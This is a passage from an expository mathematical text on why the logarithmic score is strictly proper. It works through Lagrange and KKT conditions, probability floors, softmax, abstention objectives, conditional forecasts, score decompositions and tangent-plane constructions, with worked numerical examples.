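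A matrix of this kind is negative definite if the function curves downwards in every direction. To test this, let the probabilities q_1 to q_{K−1} change in the proportions v_1 to v_{K−1}, where at least one v_j is not zero. Multiplying each matrix entry by the two corresponding v's and adding everything up gives the second derivative in that direction:

−(p_1 v_1²/q_1² + … + p_{K−1} v_{K−1}²/q_{K−1}²) − p_K (v_1 + … + v_{K−1})²/q_K²

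Every term is a square times a number that is zero or negative, so the total is at most zero. At least one v_j is nonzero and its p_j is positive, so the total is strictly negative. The Hessian is therefore negative definite at every report with positive entries.

For the running example at q = p, the matrix has −7 and −8.33 on its diagonal and −5 off the diagonal. The table compares it with the saddle. To treat the two functions alike, let z = −x − y be the change in a third quantity needed to keep the total fixed.

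| Change in the three quantities | Second derivative of −x² − y² + 4xy | Second derivative of the expected score at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | −2 | −7 |
| (0, 1, −1) | −2 | −8.33 |
| (1, −1, 0) | −12 | −5.33 |
| (1, 1, −2) | +4 | −25.33 |

The saddle function curves downwards for every trade between two of the three quantities. It curves upwards only when two of them rise together while the third falls, so checking every pairwise trade would not reveal the upward curvature.

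The notes *Positive Definite Matrices* give the standard test for a local maximum, which is that the Hessian is negative definite at a stationary point. Here the Hessian is negative definite everywhere, so p has a higher expected score than every other report with positive entries. Along the straight line from p to any such report, the slope of the expected score starts at zero, because p is stationary, and then keeps decreasing, so the expected score falls.

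The calculation is shorter if we keep all K probabilities as variables. The expected score is then Σ p_k ln q_k, and its mixed second derivatives are all zero because each term contains only one q_k. The second derivative with respect to each q_k is −p_k/q_k², which is negative, so the function is strictly concave. The reports that sum to 1 form a convex subset of the positive vectors, so the function is strictly concave on them too. The entry's first proof had mixed derivatives only because it eliminated q_K.

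The argument assumes that every p_k and q_k is positive, and the Lagrange equations leave out the constraint q_k ≥ 0. If every p_k is positive, this doesn't matter, because the solution q = p satisfies the constraint and any report containing a zero has infinite expected loss. But if p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), the equation for outcome 3 is 0/q_3 = λ, so λ must be 0, while the other two equations require λ to be positive. The Lagrange equations then have no solution, even though the honest report q = p is still the best one.

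## How do the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions complete the proof?

The Lagrange equations have no solution when an outcome has true probability zero, because they omit the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend Lagrange's method to inequality constraints such as q_k ≥ 0, and they give q = p for every true distribution. Kuhn and Tucker published the conditions in 1951. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, notes that Karush had already stated them in an unpublished 1939 master's thesis.

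### The four conditions

The problem is to minimise the expected log loss −Σ p_k ln q_k over all reports with Σ q_k = 1 and every q_k ≥ 0. Here Σ runs over all K outcomes, and a null outcome contributes zero to the loss whatever its q_k. As before, λ is the multiplier on the total. Each constraint q_k ≥ 0 now has a multiplier of its own, μ_k, so the Lagrangian becomes

−Σ p_k ln q_k + λ(Σ q_k − 1) − Σ μ_k q_k

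The KKT conditions are as follows.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | −p_k/q_k + λ − μ_k = 0 | A small change in any q_k has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian |
| Feasibility | Σ q_k = 1 and q_k ≥ 0 | The report is a probability distribution |
| Non-negative multipliers | μ_k ≥ 0 | The constraint can hold q_k up but cannot hold it down |
| Complementary slackness | μ_k q_k = 0 | A multiplier can be positive only where q_k is zero |

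For a null outcome, the loss term has zero slope everywhere, even at q_k = 0, so the stationarity condition is λ − μ_k = 0.

The ratio p_k/q_k is the rate at which extra probability on outcome k lowers the expected loss, and λ is the multiplier for the constraint that the forecast probabilities sum to 1. Stationarity gives μ_k = λ − p_k/q_k, so μ_k is the amount by which the rate for outcome k falls below λ. By complementary slackness, any outcome whose rate is below λ gets no probability.

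### Solving them by cases

Suppose outcome k is possible. Then q_k must be positive, because a zero would make the expected loss infinite. Complementary slackness gives μ_k = 0, and stationarity gives q_k = p_k/λ. Since p_k and q_k are both positive, λ is too.

Now suppose outcome k is null. Stationarity gives μ_k = λ, which is positive, so complementary slackness forces q_k = 0.

The reported probabilities of the possible outcomes therefore sum to 1. Summing q_k = p_k/λ over these outcomes gives 1 = 1/λ, so λ = 1 and q = p. The multiplier μ_k is 0 for each possible outcome and 1 for each null outcome. If every outcome is possible, every μ_k is 0 and the calculation reduces to the Lagrange multiplier calculation.

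### The price of an impossible outcome

For p = (0.7, 0.3, 0), the solution is q = p, with λ = 1, μ_1 = μ_2 = 0 and μ_3 = 1. The expected loss is the entropy of p, 0.611 nats.

The multiplier μ_3 is the rate at which the expected loss rises as the forecaster moves probability to outcome 3, whose true probability is 0. Moving 0.01 there should raise the expected loss by about 0.01 nats. The actual increase is 0.01005 nats if the forecaster takes the 0.01 from the other two outcomes in proportion, 0.01007 if it all comes from outcome 1, and 0.01017 if it all comes from outcome 2.

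The same multiplier measures how much the forecaster would gain if the scorer relaxed the constraint. Suppose the scorer accepted a reported probability of −0.01 for outcome 3. The report (0.707, 0.303, −0.01) still sums to 1, and the negative entry doesn't affect the expected loss because outcome 3 never occurs. Raising the other two entries lowers the expected loss by ln 1.01, or about 0.00995. With no lower limit on q_3, the forecaster could always reduce the expected loss further by lowering q_3 and raising the other two, so no report would be best. This is why the Lagrange equations, which ignore the limit, have no solution here.

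### Why the solution is a minimum

The expected loss is a convex function of the report, because −ln q_k is convex and the weights p_k are not negative. The tangent plane to a convex function never rises above its graph. Drawing the plane at q = p gives, for every report q,

L(p, q) ≥ L(p, p) + Σ s_k (q_k − p_k)

where s_k is the slope of the loss in q_k at p. Davenport and Romberg (2026), in *Optimality conditions for constrained optimization*, use this inequality as a test of optimality. If the sum on the right is at least zero for every allowed q, no allowed report can beat p. They also prove the converse, that a minimum always passes the test.

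By stationarity, the slope s_k equals μ_k − λ. It is −1 for a possible outcome and 0 for a null one. If q puts a total of m on null outcomes, its entries for the possible outcomes sum to 1 − m, while those of p sum to 1. The sum is therefore −((1 − m) − 1) = m, and

L(p, q) ≥ L(p, p) + m

This is the same bound, including the wasted probability, as in the tangent-line proof of Gibbs' inequality. Both proofs use ln t ≤ t − 1 with t = q_k/p_k, because multiplying it by p_k and rearranging gives the tangent-line bound on −p_k ln q_k at q_k = p_k. But the earlier proof requires guessing that p is the best report, which we can derive from the KKT conditions.

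Without convexity, the conditions can hold at a very bad report. Under the score q_k², the report we found with the Lagrange condition was the worst possible, yet it also satisfies all four KKT conditions for maximising the score, with every μ_k equal to zero. Tibshirani, Mogali and Hu (2016), in *KKT conditions*, state that the conditions are sufficient for any problem, convex or not. But their stationarity condition requires the report to minimise the whole Lagrangian, while the version in the table requires only zero slopes. The two requirements are equivalent for a convex problem.

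TTIC's *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026), a set of lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, treats a KKT solution as a certificate that anyone can check. For a valid report, the Lagrangian equals the expected loss minus Σ μ_k q_k, so it cannot exceed the loss. The lowest value of the Lagrangian is then a lower bound on the loss of every valid report. If we choose any positive λ and set μ_k = λ for the null outcomes, this lower bound works out as

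entropy + ln λ + 1 − λ

When p = (0.7, 0.3, 0), the lower bound on the expected loss of any report is 0.304 with λ = 2, 0.418 with λ = 0.5, and 0.611 with λ = 1. The honest report's expected loss equals the last of these bounds, so no report can have a lower one.

### Why every minimum satisfies the conditions

Some problems have a minimum at which the KKT conditions fail. TTIC gives the example of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. The only allowed value is x = 0, so it is the minimum. But x² has slope zero there, so no multiple of the constraint's slope can balance the objective's slope of 1.

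Farina shows that this cannot happen when the constraints are linear, and both Σ q_k = 1 and q_k ≥ 0 are linear. In lecture slides from Michigan State University, Munch (2026) combines the two directions in one theorem: for a convex objective with linear constraints, a point is a minimum if and only if it satisfies the KKT conditions.

For the log loss, we can also show directly that an optimal report satisfies the four KKT conditions. If a report gives any probability to a null outcome, moving that probability to a possible outcome lowers the expected loss. If two possible outcomes have different ratios p_k/q_k, moving a little probability from the outcome with the lower ratio to the one with the higher ratio also lowers it. An optimal report therefore gives null outcomes zero probability and has the same ratio for every possible outcome. All four conditions then hold with λ equal to that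 ratio, μ_k = λ for null outcomes, and μ_k = 0 for possible ones.

### Uniqueness without strict convexity

Every minimum satisfies the KKT conditions, and q = p is their only solution, so no other report can tie with p. When every outcome is possible, a common shortcut is to note that the expected loss is strictly convex and therefore has only one minimum. Strict convexity can fail when some outcomes have probability zero.

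Consider four outcomes with p = (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The reports (0.63, 0.27, 0.1, 0) and (0.63, 0.27, 0, 0.1) have the same expected loss, 0.105 nats above the minimum, and so does every report on the line segment between them. The expected loss is therefore not strictly convex. With only one null outcome, it is strictly convex on the simplex, because the other entries determine the probability reported for that outcome.

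The minimum is still unique. Suppose a report q has the same expected loss as p. If q differed from p on some possible outcome, the average of the two reports would have a lower expected loss than either, because −ln is strictly convex. This is impossible because p is a minimum, so q_k = p_k for every possible outcome. These probabilities sum to 1, so q assigns zero probability to the null outcomes, and q = p.

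Tibshirani and colleagues note that if only one point minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, it must be the solution. That result doesn't apply when some outcomes have probability zero, because the Lagrangian then has many minimisers even though the original problem has only one. For such an outcome, λ − μ_k = 0, so q_k drops out of the Lagrangian. With p = (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), for example, the vector (0.7, 0.3, 5, 0) minimises the Lagrangian just as well as p does. Complementary slackness requires μ_3 q_3 = 0, which rules this vector out because μ_3 = 1 and q_3 = 5.

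Uniqueness also follows from the theory of proper scores. The negative entropy Σ p_k ln p_k is strictly convex in p over the whole simplex, including its edges. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, proves that any score built from the tangent planes of such a function is strictly proper, even if some scores are minus infinity. The proof must allow for vertical tangent planes, which the negative entropy has at the edges of the simplex, where the logarithmic score can be minus infinity.

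### A floor under every probability

The constraint q_k ≥ 0 never moves the optimal report away from p, because p already satisfies it, but a stricter constraint can. For example, if a scorer requires every reported probability to be at least 0.01 to avoid infinite losses, a forecaster who believes (0.70, 0.295, 0.005) can no longer report honestly.

Only complementary slackness and feasibility change. Slackness becomes μ_k (q_k − 0.01) = 0, so each outcome is either at the floor or has μ_k = 0 and q_k = p_k/λ. Try outcome 3 at the floor and the other two above it. The total is then

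0.70/λ + 0.295/λ + 0.01 = 1

which gives λ = 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. The report is about (0.6965, 0.2935, 0.01), and μ_3 = λ − 0.005/0.01 = 0.505. This is positive, so all the conditions hold and the report is the best one available.

The forecaster loses about 0.0015 nats by obeying the rule, or 15 pence if a client pays £100 per nat. Using μ_3, we estimate that lowering the floor to 0.009 would reduce this loss by about 0.0005 nats. The exact reduction is 0.00048 nats.

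The report (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) puts outcomes 2 and 3 at the floor and satisfies every condition except the sign condition on the multipliers. Its λ is 0.70/0.98, or 0.714, so μ_2 = 0.714 − 29.5 = −28.8. Because μ_2 is negative, the forecaster would lower the expected loss by raising q_2 off the floor. The report's expected loss is about 1.40, more than twice the 0.638 of the best report.

In general, q_k is the larger of p_k/λ and 0.01, and we choose λ so that the entries sum to 1. Raising λ lowers every entry above the floor, so only one value works. Tibshirani and colleagues solve a similar problem, in which a transmitter divides its power among several channels. Engineers call the method water-filling because it resembles pouring a fixed amount of water over uneven ground until it settles at one level. Channels whose ground is above that level get no power.

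Raising 0.005 to 0.01 and then dividing every entry by the new total, 1.005, doesn't give a valid report, because it lowers outcome 3 to about 0.00995, which is below the floor. An outcome can also end up at the floor when its true probability is slightly higher. For p = (0.98995, 0.01005, 0), raising outcome 3 to 0.01 and scaling the others down so that the total is 1 would leave outcome 2 at about 0.00995, so the best report is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

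The floor also hides information from the recipient. A forecaster who believes (0.7035, 0.2965, 0) gives the same report, to four decimal places, as the one who believes (0.70, 0.295, 0.005). From the report (0.6965, 0.2935, 0.01), the recipient can work out the ratio of the forecaster's probabilities for outcomes 1 and 2, but can learn only that the probability for outcome 3 is 0.01 or less. With the floor, the logarithmic score is no longer strictly proper for beliefs that give any outcome a probability below 0.01.

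### Softmax

Machine-learning classifiers usually avoid the constraints altogether. The model produces K unrestricted numbers z_1, …, z_K, known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

q_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Every q_k is positive and they sum to 1, whatever the logits are. In terms of the logits, the expected loss is

−Σ p_k z_k + ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

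and its derivative with respect to z_k is q_k − p_k. If every outcome is possible, the gradient is zero exactly when q = p. The logits themselves are not unique, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The derivative q_k − p_k equals q_k (1 − p_k/q_k), and at λ = 1 the bracketed factor is the KKT multiplier μ_k. A zero gradient is therefore the same condition as complementary slackness, μ_k q_k = 0.

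For a null outcome, the derivative with respect to z_k is q_k, which no finite logit can make zero. The model can approach the honest report only by lowering z_k without limit. Suppose p = (0.7, 0.3, 0), all the logits start equal, and gradient descent takes steps of size 1. After 1,000 steps q_3 is about 0.0007, and after 10,000 it is about 0.00007. Progress slows because the slope of the loss in z_3 shrinks with q_3, even though the slope in q_3 remains close to 1.

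Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) study single forecasts that can serve many later decisions. Their paper, *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, treats forecasts containing zeros as limits of this kind. The logits of the excluded outcomes go to minus infinity relative to the others, and the loss is infinite if an excluded outcome occurs. When a decision rule needs finite logits, they mix a little of the uniform distribution into the forecast inside the rule and leave the forecast itself unchanged. For (0.7, 0.3, 0), a 3% share of the uniform distribution gives (0.689, 0.301, 0.01). This raises the expected log loss by 0.0101 nats, only slightly more than the 0.01005 nats for the best report that gives every outcome a probability of at least 0.01.

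### Adding a reserve option

The KKT conditions give q = p because of the particular objective, and a small change to the objective can give a very different answer. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, train classifiers that can abstain from uncertain cases. Their model divides a total of 1 among the K classes and a reserve, q_0, and training aims to maximise

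Σ p_k ln(r q_k + q_0)

where r is a positive number that the designer chooses. This is Kelly betting with the option of keeping some cash. A stake on the winning outcome returns r times its size, and the reserve keeps its value whatever happens.

Butt and colleagues use the KKT conditions to show that, if the best reserve is positive, then

q_k = max(p_k/λ − q_0/r, 0)

Multiplying each stationarity condition by its share and adding the results shows that λ is 1 again. An outcome now gets nothing if its probability is at or below q_0/r. For the running example (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with r = 2.5, the best allocation puts 0.167 on outcome 1, nothing on outcomes 2 and 3, and 0.833 in reserve. A reader who took the class outputs for a forecast would conclude that outcome 2 was impossible, although its probability is 0.3.

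The paper also works out how the best choice depends on r. If r is below 1, it is best to hold everything in reserve. If r is above K, the best reserve is zero, and Gibbs' inequality gives q = p. Butt and colleagues call the range between 1 and K the mixed regime, but holding everything in reserve can still be best there. In the running example with r = 2, a stake on outcome 1 returns 2 × 0.5 = 1 on average, which is no more than cash and carries more risk, so it is best to hold everything in reserve.

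When r = K, the best allocation may not be unique. With r = 3, for example, the honest report with no reserve does as well as staking (0.3, 0.1, 0) and keeping 0.6 in reserve, because keeping 0.3 in reserve has the same result as staking 0.1 on each of the three outcomes.

This objective is meant for deciding when to abstain, and Butt and colleagues find that it helps. They trained a classifier to grade the severity of 266,170 medical device reports submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. Letting the classifier abstain on about a tenth of the test reports raised its accuracy on the rest from 94.68% to 97.23%.

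## Why does the result hold for conditional distributions?

Forecasters usually have some information before they make a forecast. For example, a meteorologist has looked at today's pressure chart, and an image classifier has received an image. If x is this information, the forecast is a function that gives a distribution q(· | x) for each possible x. The expected log loss is lowest when this function is the conditional distribution P(Y | X = x), where Y is the outcome and X is the random variable whose observed value is x.

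Extending the result to conditional distributions takes one short extra step. Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic supervised learning* that the conditional case needs its own proof, because the definition of a proper score involves a single distribution and no information to condition on.

### A separate problem for each x

Suppose first that X has finitely many possible values, and write p(· | x) for the true conditional distribution. By the law of iterated expectations, we can average the loss in two stages, first over the outcomes for a fixed x and then over the values of x:

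E[−ln q(Y | X)] = Σ P(X = x) L(p(· | x), q(· | x))

Each term of the sum contains the forecast for only one value of x, so a forecaster who can choose any function can minimise the terms separately. By Gibbs' inequality, each term is lowest when q(· | x) = p(· | x), so the whole sum is too. Another function can reach the same minimum only if it minimises every term with positive weight, which means that it equals p(· | x) for every x that can occur.

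If X is continuous, such as a temperature, an integral replaces the sum. The extra loss from reporting q is the average over x of the divergence between p(· | x) and q(· | x). Because this divergence is never negative, the average would be at least 0.001 if the divergence exceeded 0.01 on a set of x with probability 0.1. The average is therefore zero only if the divergence is zero with probability 1, so the optimal forecast equals p(· | x) for almost every x. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove the same result for every strictly proper score.

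For example, suppose that there are two equally likely contexts, A and B, whose average is the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| | Context A | Context B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Expected loss from reporting the context's distribution | 0.802 | 1.089 | 0.945 |
| Expected loss from always reporting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.887 | 1.172 | 1.030 |
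| Difference | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

A forecaster who learns that the context is B should expect a higher loss than before, 1.089 instead of 1.030, because the outcome is harder to predict in B. Not updating the forecast would raise the expected loss further, to 1.172.

### Values of x with probability zero

If some x never occurs, its term in the sum has weight zero, so the forecast for it has no effect on the expected loss. The same is true when a scorer annuls a conditional question unless x happens and the forecaster is certain that x won't happen.

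If X is continuous, such as temperature, each single value has probability zero, so changing the forecast only at exactly 17.3 degrees does not change the expected loss. Probability theory likewise defines the conditional distribution only up to a set of x with probability zero. In practice, continuity often removes this ambiguity. If p(· | x) and q(· | x) both vary continuously with temperature and agree at almost every temperature between 0 and 30 degrees, they agree at all of them.

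Continuity doesn't help at 40 degrees if temperatures in the data never exceed 30. Gressmann and colleagues warn that, outside the range of the data, a model's estimate of its own uncertainty may be as wildly inaccurate as its predictions.

When a statistician fits one function to all the data, a rare context, unlike an impossible one, still affects the overall expected loss, but only slightly. If context A had a probability of 0.001, reporting (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) there instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would raise that loss by only 0.0003 nats. For a human forecaster who reports after learning that the context is A, the same error raises the expected loss by 0.297 nats, however rare A is.

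### Two forecasters can both be right

The true conditional distribution depends on the information we condition on. Suppose one forecaster sees the context and another does not. In context A, the first reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Both have reported the true distribution given what they know. Across all the occasions when the second forecaster reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three outcomes occur with those frequencies in the long run.

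The forecaster who sees the context still has the lower expected loss. Holzmann and Eulert prove that extra information never raises the expected loss of someone who uses it correctly. It lowers the loss unless the outcome is independent of the new information, given what the forecaster already knew.

This result lets us compare two forecasters only when one knows everything the other knows. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which neither does. Two forecasters each report a probability of 0.25 or 0.75 for some event, and the four pairs of reports are equally common. The event never happens when both report 0.25, always happens when both report 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each forecaster is right, because the event happens in a quarter of the cases where that forecaster reports 0.25 and in three quarters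 of the cases where that forecaster reports 0.75.

Someone who sees both reports should give a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. Averaging the reports gives 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 instead, which is wrong whenever the forecasters agree. The expected log loss is 0.562 for each forecaster alone, 0.490 for the average and 0.347 for the best use of both reports, so averaging achieves only about a third of the possible improvement here.

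Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that when neither forecaster has all of the other's information, theory does not determine who will score better. The ranking can depend on the score. Suppose an event happens half the time. One forecaster correctly reports a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, and another knows the answer for certain on 30% of occasions and otherwise reports 0.5. The second forecaster has the lower expected log loss, 0.485 against 0.500, but the first has the lower expected squared error, 0.160 against 0.175.

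### What the information is worth

The 0.084 nats that a forecaster gains by seeing the context X is the mutual information between X and the outcome. It equals the entropy of the outcome minus its average entropy once X is known, and the average divergence of p(· | x) from the overall distribution. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, stresses that this gain is an exact limit under log loss. No method can use X to beat the overall distribution by more, and only the true conditional distribution gains the full amount. Catt credits the identity to DelSole's work on climate predictability.

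If a client pays £100 per nat, seeing the context is worth about £8.40 per forecast. Summarising or blurring the information can reduce its value but not increase it. Suppose the forecaster instead sees a signal that names the right context 80% of the time. The correct report is then (0.62, 0.24, 0.14) after signal A and (0.38, 0.36, 0.26) after signal B. The expected loss is 1.000, so the gain is 0.030 nats, about a third of the gain from seeing the context itself.

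Catt also shows that the value of the same information can rise and fall as forecasts extend further ahead. In one example, a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, knowing this month's value is worth 0.14 nats for predicting next month, 0.0004 nats for predicting six months ahead, and about 0.5 nats for predicting the same month next year. A forecaster who does no better than the overall distribution at six months may therefore be using a good method but lack useful information.

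### Splitting the loss into three parts

A high loss can have several causes. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that competing forecasters may have incomplete information, use a wrong model or suffer from estimation noise. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate lack of information from its misuse by applying the law of iterated expectations twice.

Suppose x is available and the forecaster reports s, which may be the same for several values of x. Let c be the true distribution of outcomes over all the occasions on which the report is s. The forecaster is calibrated if c = s. Treat the report itself as the information. By the argument for conditional forecasts, the expected loss is the average divergence between c and s plus the average entropy of c. But c ignores whatever x reveals beyond s, so its expected loss exceeds that of p(· | x) by the average divergence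 between the two. Writing D for the divergence, with the true distribution first, we get

expected loss = average D(c, s) + average D(p(· | x), c) + average entropy of p(· | x)

The three terms are miscalibration, lost information and irreducible uncertainty. Under log loss, the lost information is the conditional mutual information between x and the outcome given s.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Lost information | Irreducible uncertainty | Expected loss |
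|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.047 | 0.084 | 0.945 | 1.077 |
| Always reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0.084 | 0.945 | 1.030 |
| Sees the 80% signal and reports honestly | 0 | 0.055 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Sees the context but reports (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) in A and (0.2, 0.45, 0.35) in B | 0.031 | 0 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| Sees the context and reports honestly | 0 | 0 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

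Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster, because the forecaster who sees the context but exaggerates is miscalibrated, yet has a lower expected loss than the perfectly calibrated forecaster who always reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Recalibration replaces each report s with the corresponding c, which removes the miscalibration. It can't restore lost information, because it uses only the reports. In simulations with known true probabilities, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration brought the miscalibration close to zero and left the lost information essentially unchanged.

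The irreducible part is irreducible only for someone who knows just x. If another fact z would improve the forecast, we can split this part further into the value of knowing z and the uncertainty that remains after learning z.

### When contexts share parameters

The pointwise argument assumes that the forecaster can choose q(· | x) separately for each x. Most statistical models don't allow this, because they describe the whole function with a limited number of parameters, so changing the forecast for one x also changes it for others. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) therefore assumes explicitly that the model class contains the true conditional distribution. If it does, the true distribution is still the best choice, because it beats every other function, including those in the class.

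If the class does not contain the true conditional distribution, we have to minimise the whole sum over contexts. The average entropy of p(· | x) is the same for every model, so the best model has the smallest average divergence from the truth. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, traces this result to Huber in 1967 and White in 1982. *Conditional Density Estimation by Penalized Likelihood Model Selection and Applications* (2011) notes that White's analysis extends easily to conditional distributions.

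The simplest restricted class requires the same forecast in every context. In the example, its best member is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is wrong in both contexts. The best single forecast also depends on how common each context is. If context A had a probability of 0.9, it would be (0.66, 0.22, 0.12). An unrestricted forecaster would report the same two conditional distributions however common each context was, as long as both could occur. So a restricted model that was the best in its class for last year's mix of cases may not be the best for this year's, even if nothing has changed within any context.

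There may also be more than one closest model. If a coin is fair and the class allows only probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for heads, both are equally close. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) therefore works with a set of minimisers, which it calls the pseudo-true set.

Minimising a proper loss over a restricted class doesn't even guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which passes a straight-line function of x through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. In its example, half of the cases are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The rest are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1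 when x is above 1.

The curve cannot follow these steps. The best fit rises smoothly, reaching 0.75 at about x = 0.76, where only half of the cases are positive, and 0.9 at about x = 1.5, where all cases are positive. Its expected loss is 0.424, compared with 0.347 for the true conditional probabilities. A constant forecast of 0.5 is also in the class and is perfectly calibrated, but its expected loss is 0.693. The best fit gives a different probability for every x, so it keeps all the information in x, and its whole excess loss of 0.078 is due to miscalibration.

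Błasiok and colleagues also work out when calibration does follow. A forecast is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. Unlike logistic regression, a decision tree can relabel its outputs freely, because each leaf has its own probability, so fitting it well should make it calibrated. For deep neural networks, they prove an approximate version that considers only smooth relabellings. They suggest that large networks are often well calibrated because a few extra layers could carry out such a relabelling, and training would already have made any easy improvement of that kind.

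### Finite data

With a finite sample, we can minimise only the average loss on the observations. If the forecast for each x is unrestricted, the pointwise argument still applies, and the best forecast for each x matches the observed outcome frequencies among observations with that x.

These frequencies can be zero for a possible outcome. In context A, outcome 3 has a probability of 0.1, so there is a 12% chance that it never appears in 20 observations. If it is missing from the sample, the sample optimum assigns it probability zero, and the expected loss on new cases is infinite. For this reason, Mourtada considers observed frequencies generally inadequate under this loss (*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, 2025).

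The oldest remedy is Laplace's, which adds 1 to every count. If the 20 observations contain 14 of outcome 1, 6 of outcome 2 and none of outcome 3, the observed frequencies are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and Laplace's estimate is about (0.652, 0.304, 0.043). Laplace's estimate has a higher average loss on the sample than the observed frequencies, 0.656 against 0.611, but its expected loss on new cases is only 0.049 nats above the minimum. Mourtada reports that for K outcomes this excess, averaged over possible samples of size n, is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/(n + 1)), whatever the true distribution. For three outcomes and 20 observations, the bound is 0.091.

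For large samples, *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) gives the best achievable worst-case excess as about (K − 1)/(2n). We can use this formula to estimate when separate forecasts for each context beat a single pooled forecast. With M contexts, each has only its share of the n observations, and the average excess is about M(K − 1)/(2n). For three outcomes, the excess is about 2/n nats with two contexts and about 1/n with a pooled forecast. Using the context in the example improves the expected score by 0.084 nats, which should outweigh the extra 1/n after roughly a dozen observations, although the formula is crude for samples that small. If the same improvement required 100 contexts, separate forecasts would need about 1,200 observations to beat the pooled one.

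This problem is most severe when x is continuous, because no two observations share the same x. The sample optimum then gives probability 1 to the outcome observed at each x in the sample and leaves the forecast undetermined at every other x. These forecasts are useless even though their average loss on the sample is zero.

Finite data can also undo the benefit of recalibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated four classifiers on German credit records, using part of the data to estimate the frequencies that follow each report. Averaged over 100 random splits, log loss rose for all four classifiers, from 0.565 to 0.640 for logistic regression, while the Brier scores changed by less than 0.01. The difference is probably due to estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1, which log loss penalizes far more heavily.

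An estimator is consistent if its forecasts approach p(· | x) as the data accumulate. With finitely many contexts and outcomes, the observed frequencies are consistent if every context keeps occurring and the conditional distributions stay the same. With a continuous x, the statistician also has to assume a link between nearby values, such as smoothness, so that observations at one x are informative about another. The model class must contain the truth, or approximate it ever more closely as the sample grows, without being so flexible that it fits the noise. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (2021) shows how the best achievable rate of convergence under log loss depends on a measure of the class's complexity. The fitting procedure also has to get close to the minimum loss. This is easy for logistic regression because its loss is convex, but no general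 theorem guarantees it for a neural network.

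## Do other scores have the same property, and what sets the logarithm apart?

Infinitely many scores are strictly proper, so strict propriety alone is no reason to prefer the logarithm. But with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred.

### Tangents to a convex function

Write S(q, k) for the score of report q when outcome k occurs, with higher scores better. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects

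Σ p_k S(q, k)

For each fixed report q, the expected score is a linear function of p, so its graph over the simplex is a plane. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster. Under a proper score, G(p) is the height of the highest of these planes at p. The maximum of linear functions is always convex, so G is convex. The plane for report q touches the graph of G at p = q and never rises above it, so it is a tangent plane.

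We can also start from any strictly convex function G and build a score. For each report q, take the tangent plane at q. The score for outcome k is the height of this plane at corner k of the simplex, where outcome k has probability 1:

S(q, k) = G(q) + G'_k(q) − Σ q_j G'_j(q)

Here G'_k is the slope of G in q_k. The expected score of report q is the height at p of the plane tangent to G at q. This height is below G(p) unless q = p, so honest reporting is the only best choice. This form of the score is called the McCarthy-Savage representation, and Gneiting and Raftery prove that every regular strictly proper score has it. If G is convex but not strictly convex, the score is still proper, but a dishonest report can tie with the honest one. The zero-one score is an example, where G is the largest probability in the forecast.

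For the logarithmic score, G is the negative entropy, Σ q_j ln q_j. Its slope in q_k is G'_k(q) = ln q_k + 1, so Σ q_j G'_j(q) = G(q) + 1. The formula then gives S(q, k) = ln q_k.

For the Brier score, take G(q) = Σ q_j² − 1. The slope is 2q_k, and so

S(q, k) = 2q_k − Σ q_j² − 1

The Brier loss, the negative of this score, is the squared distance between the report and a vector with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. An honest report of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a Brier loss of 0.38, 0.78 or 0.98, depending on which outcome occurs, and an expected loss of 0.62. The Brier score removes the linear score's reward for exaggeration by subtracting Σ q_j², which grows as the forecaster concentrates probability on fewer outcomes.

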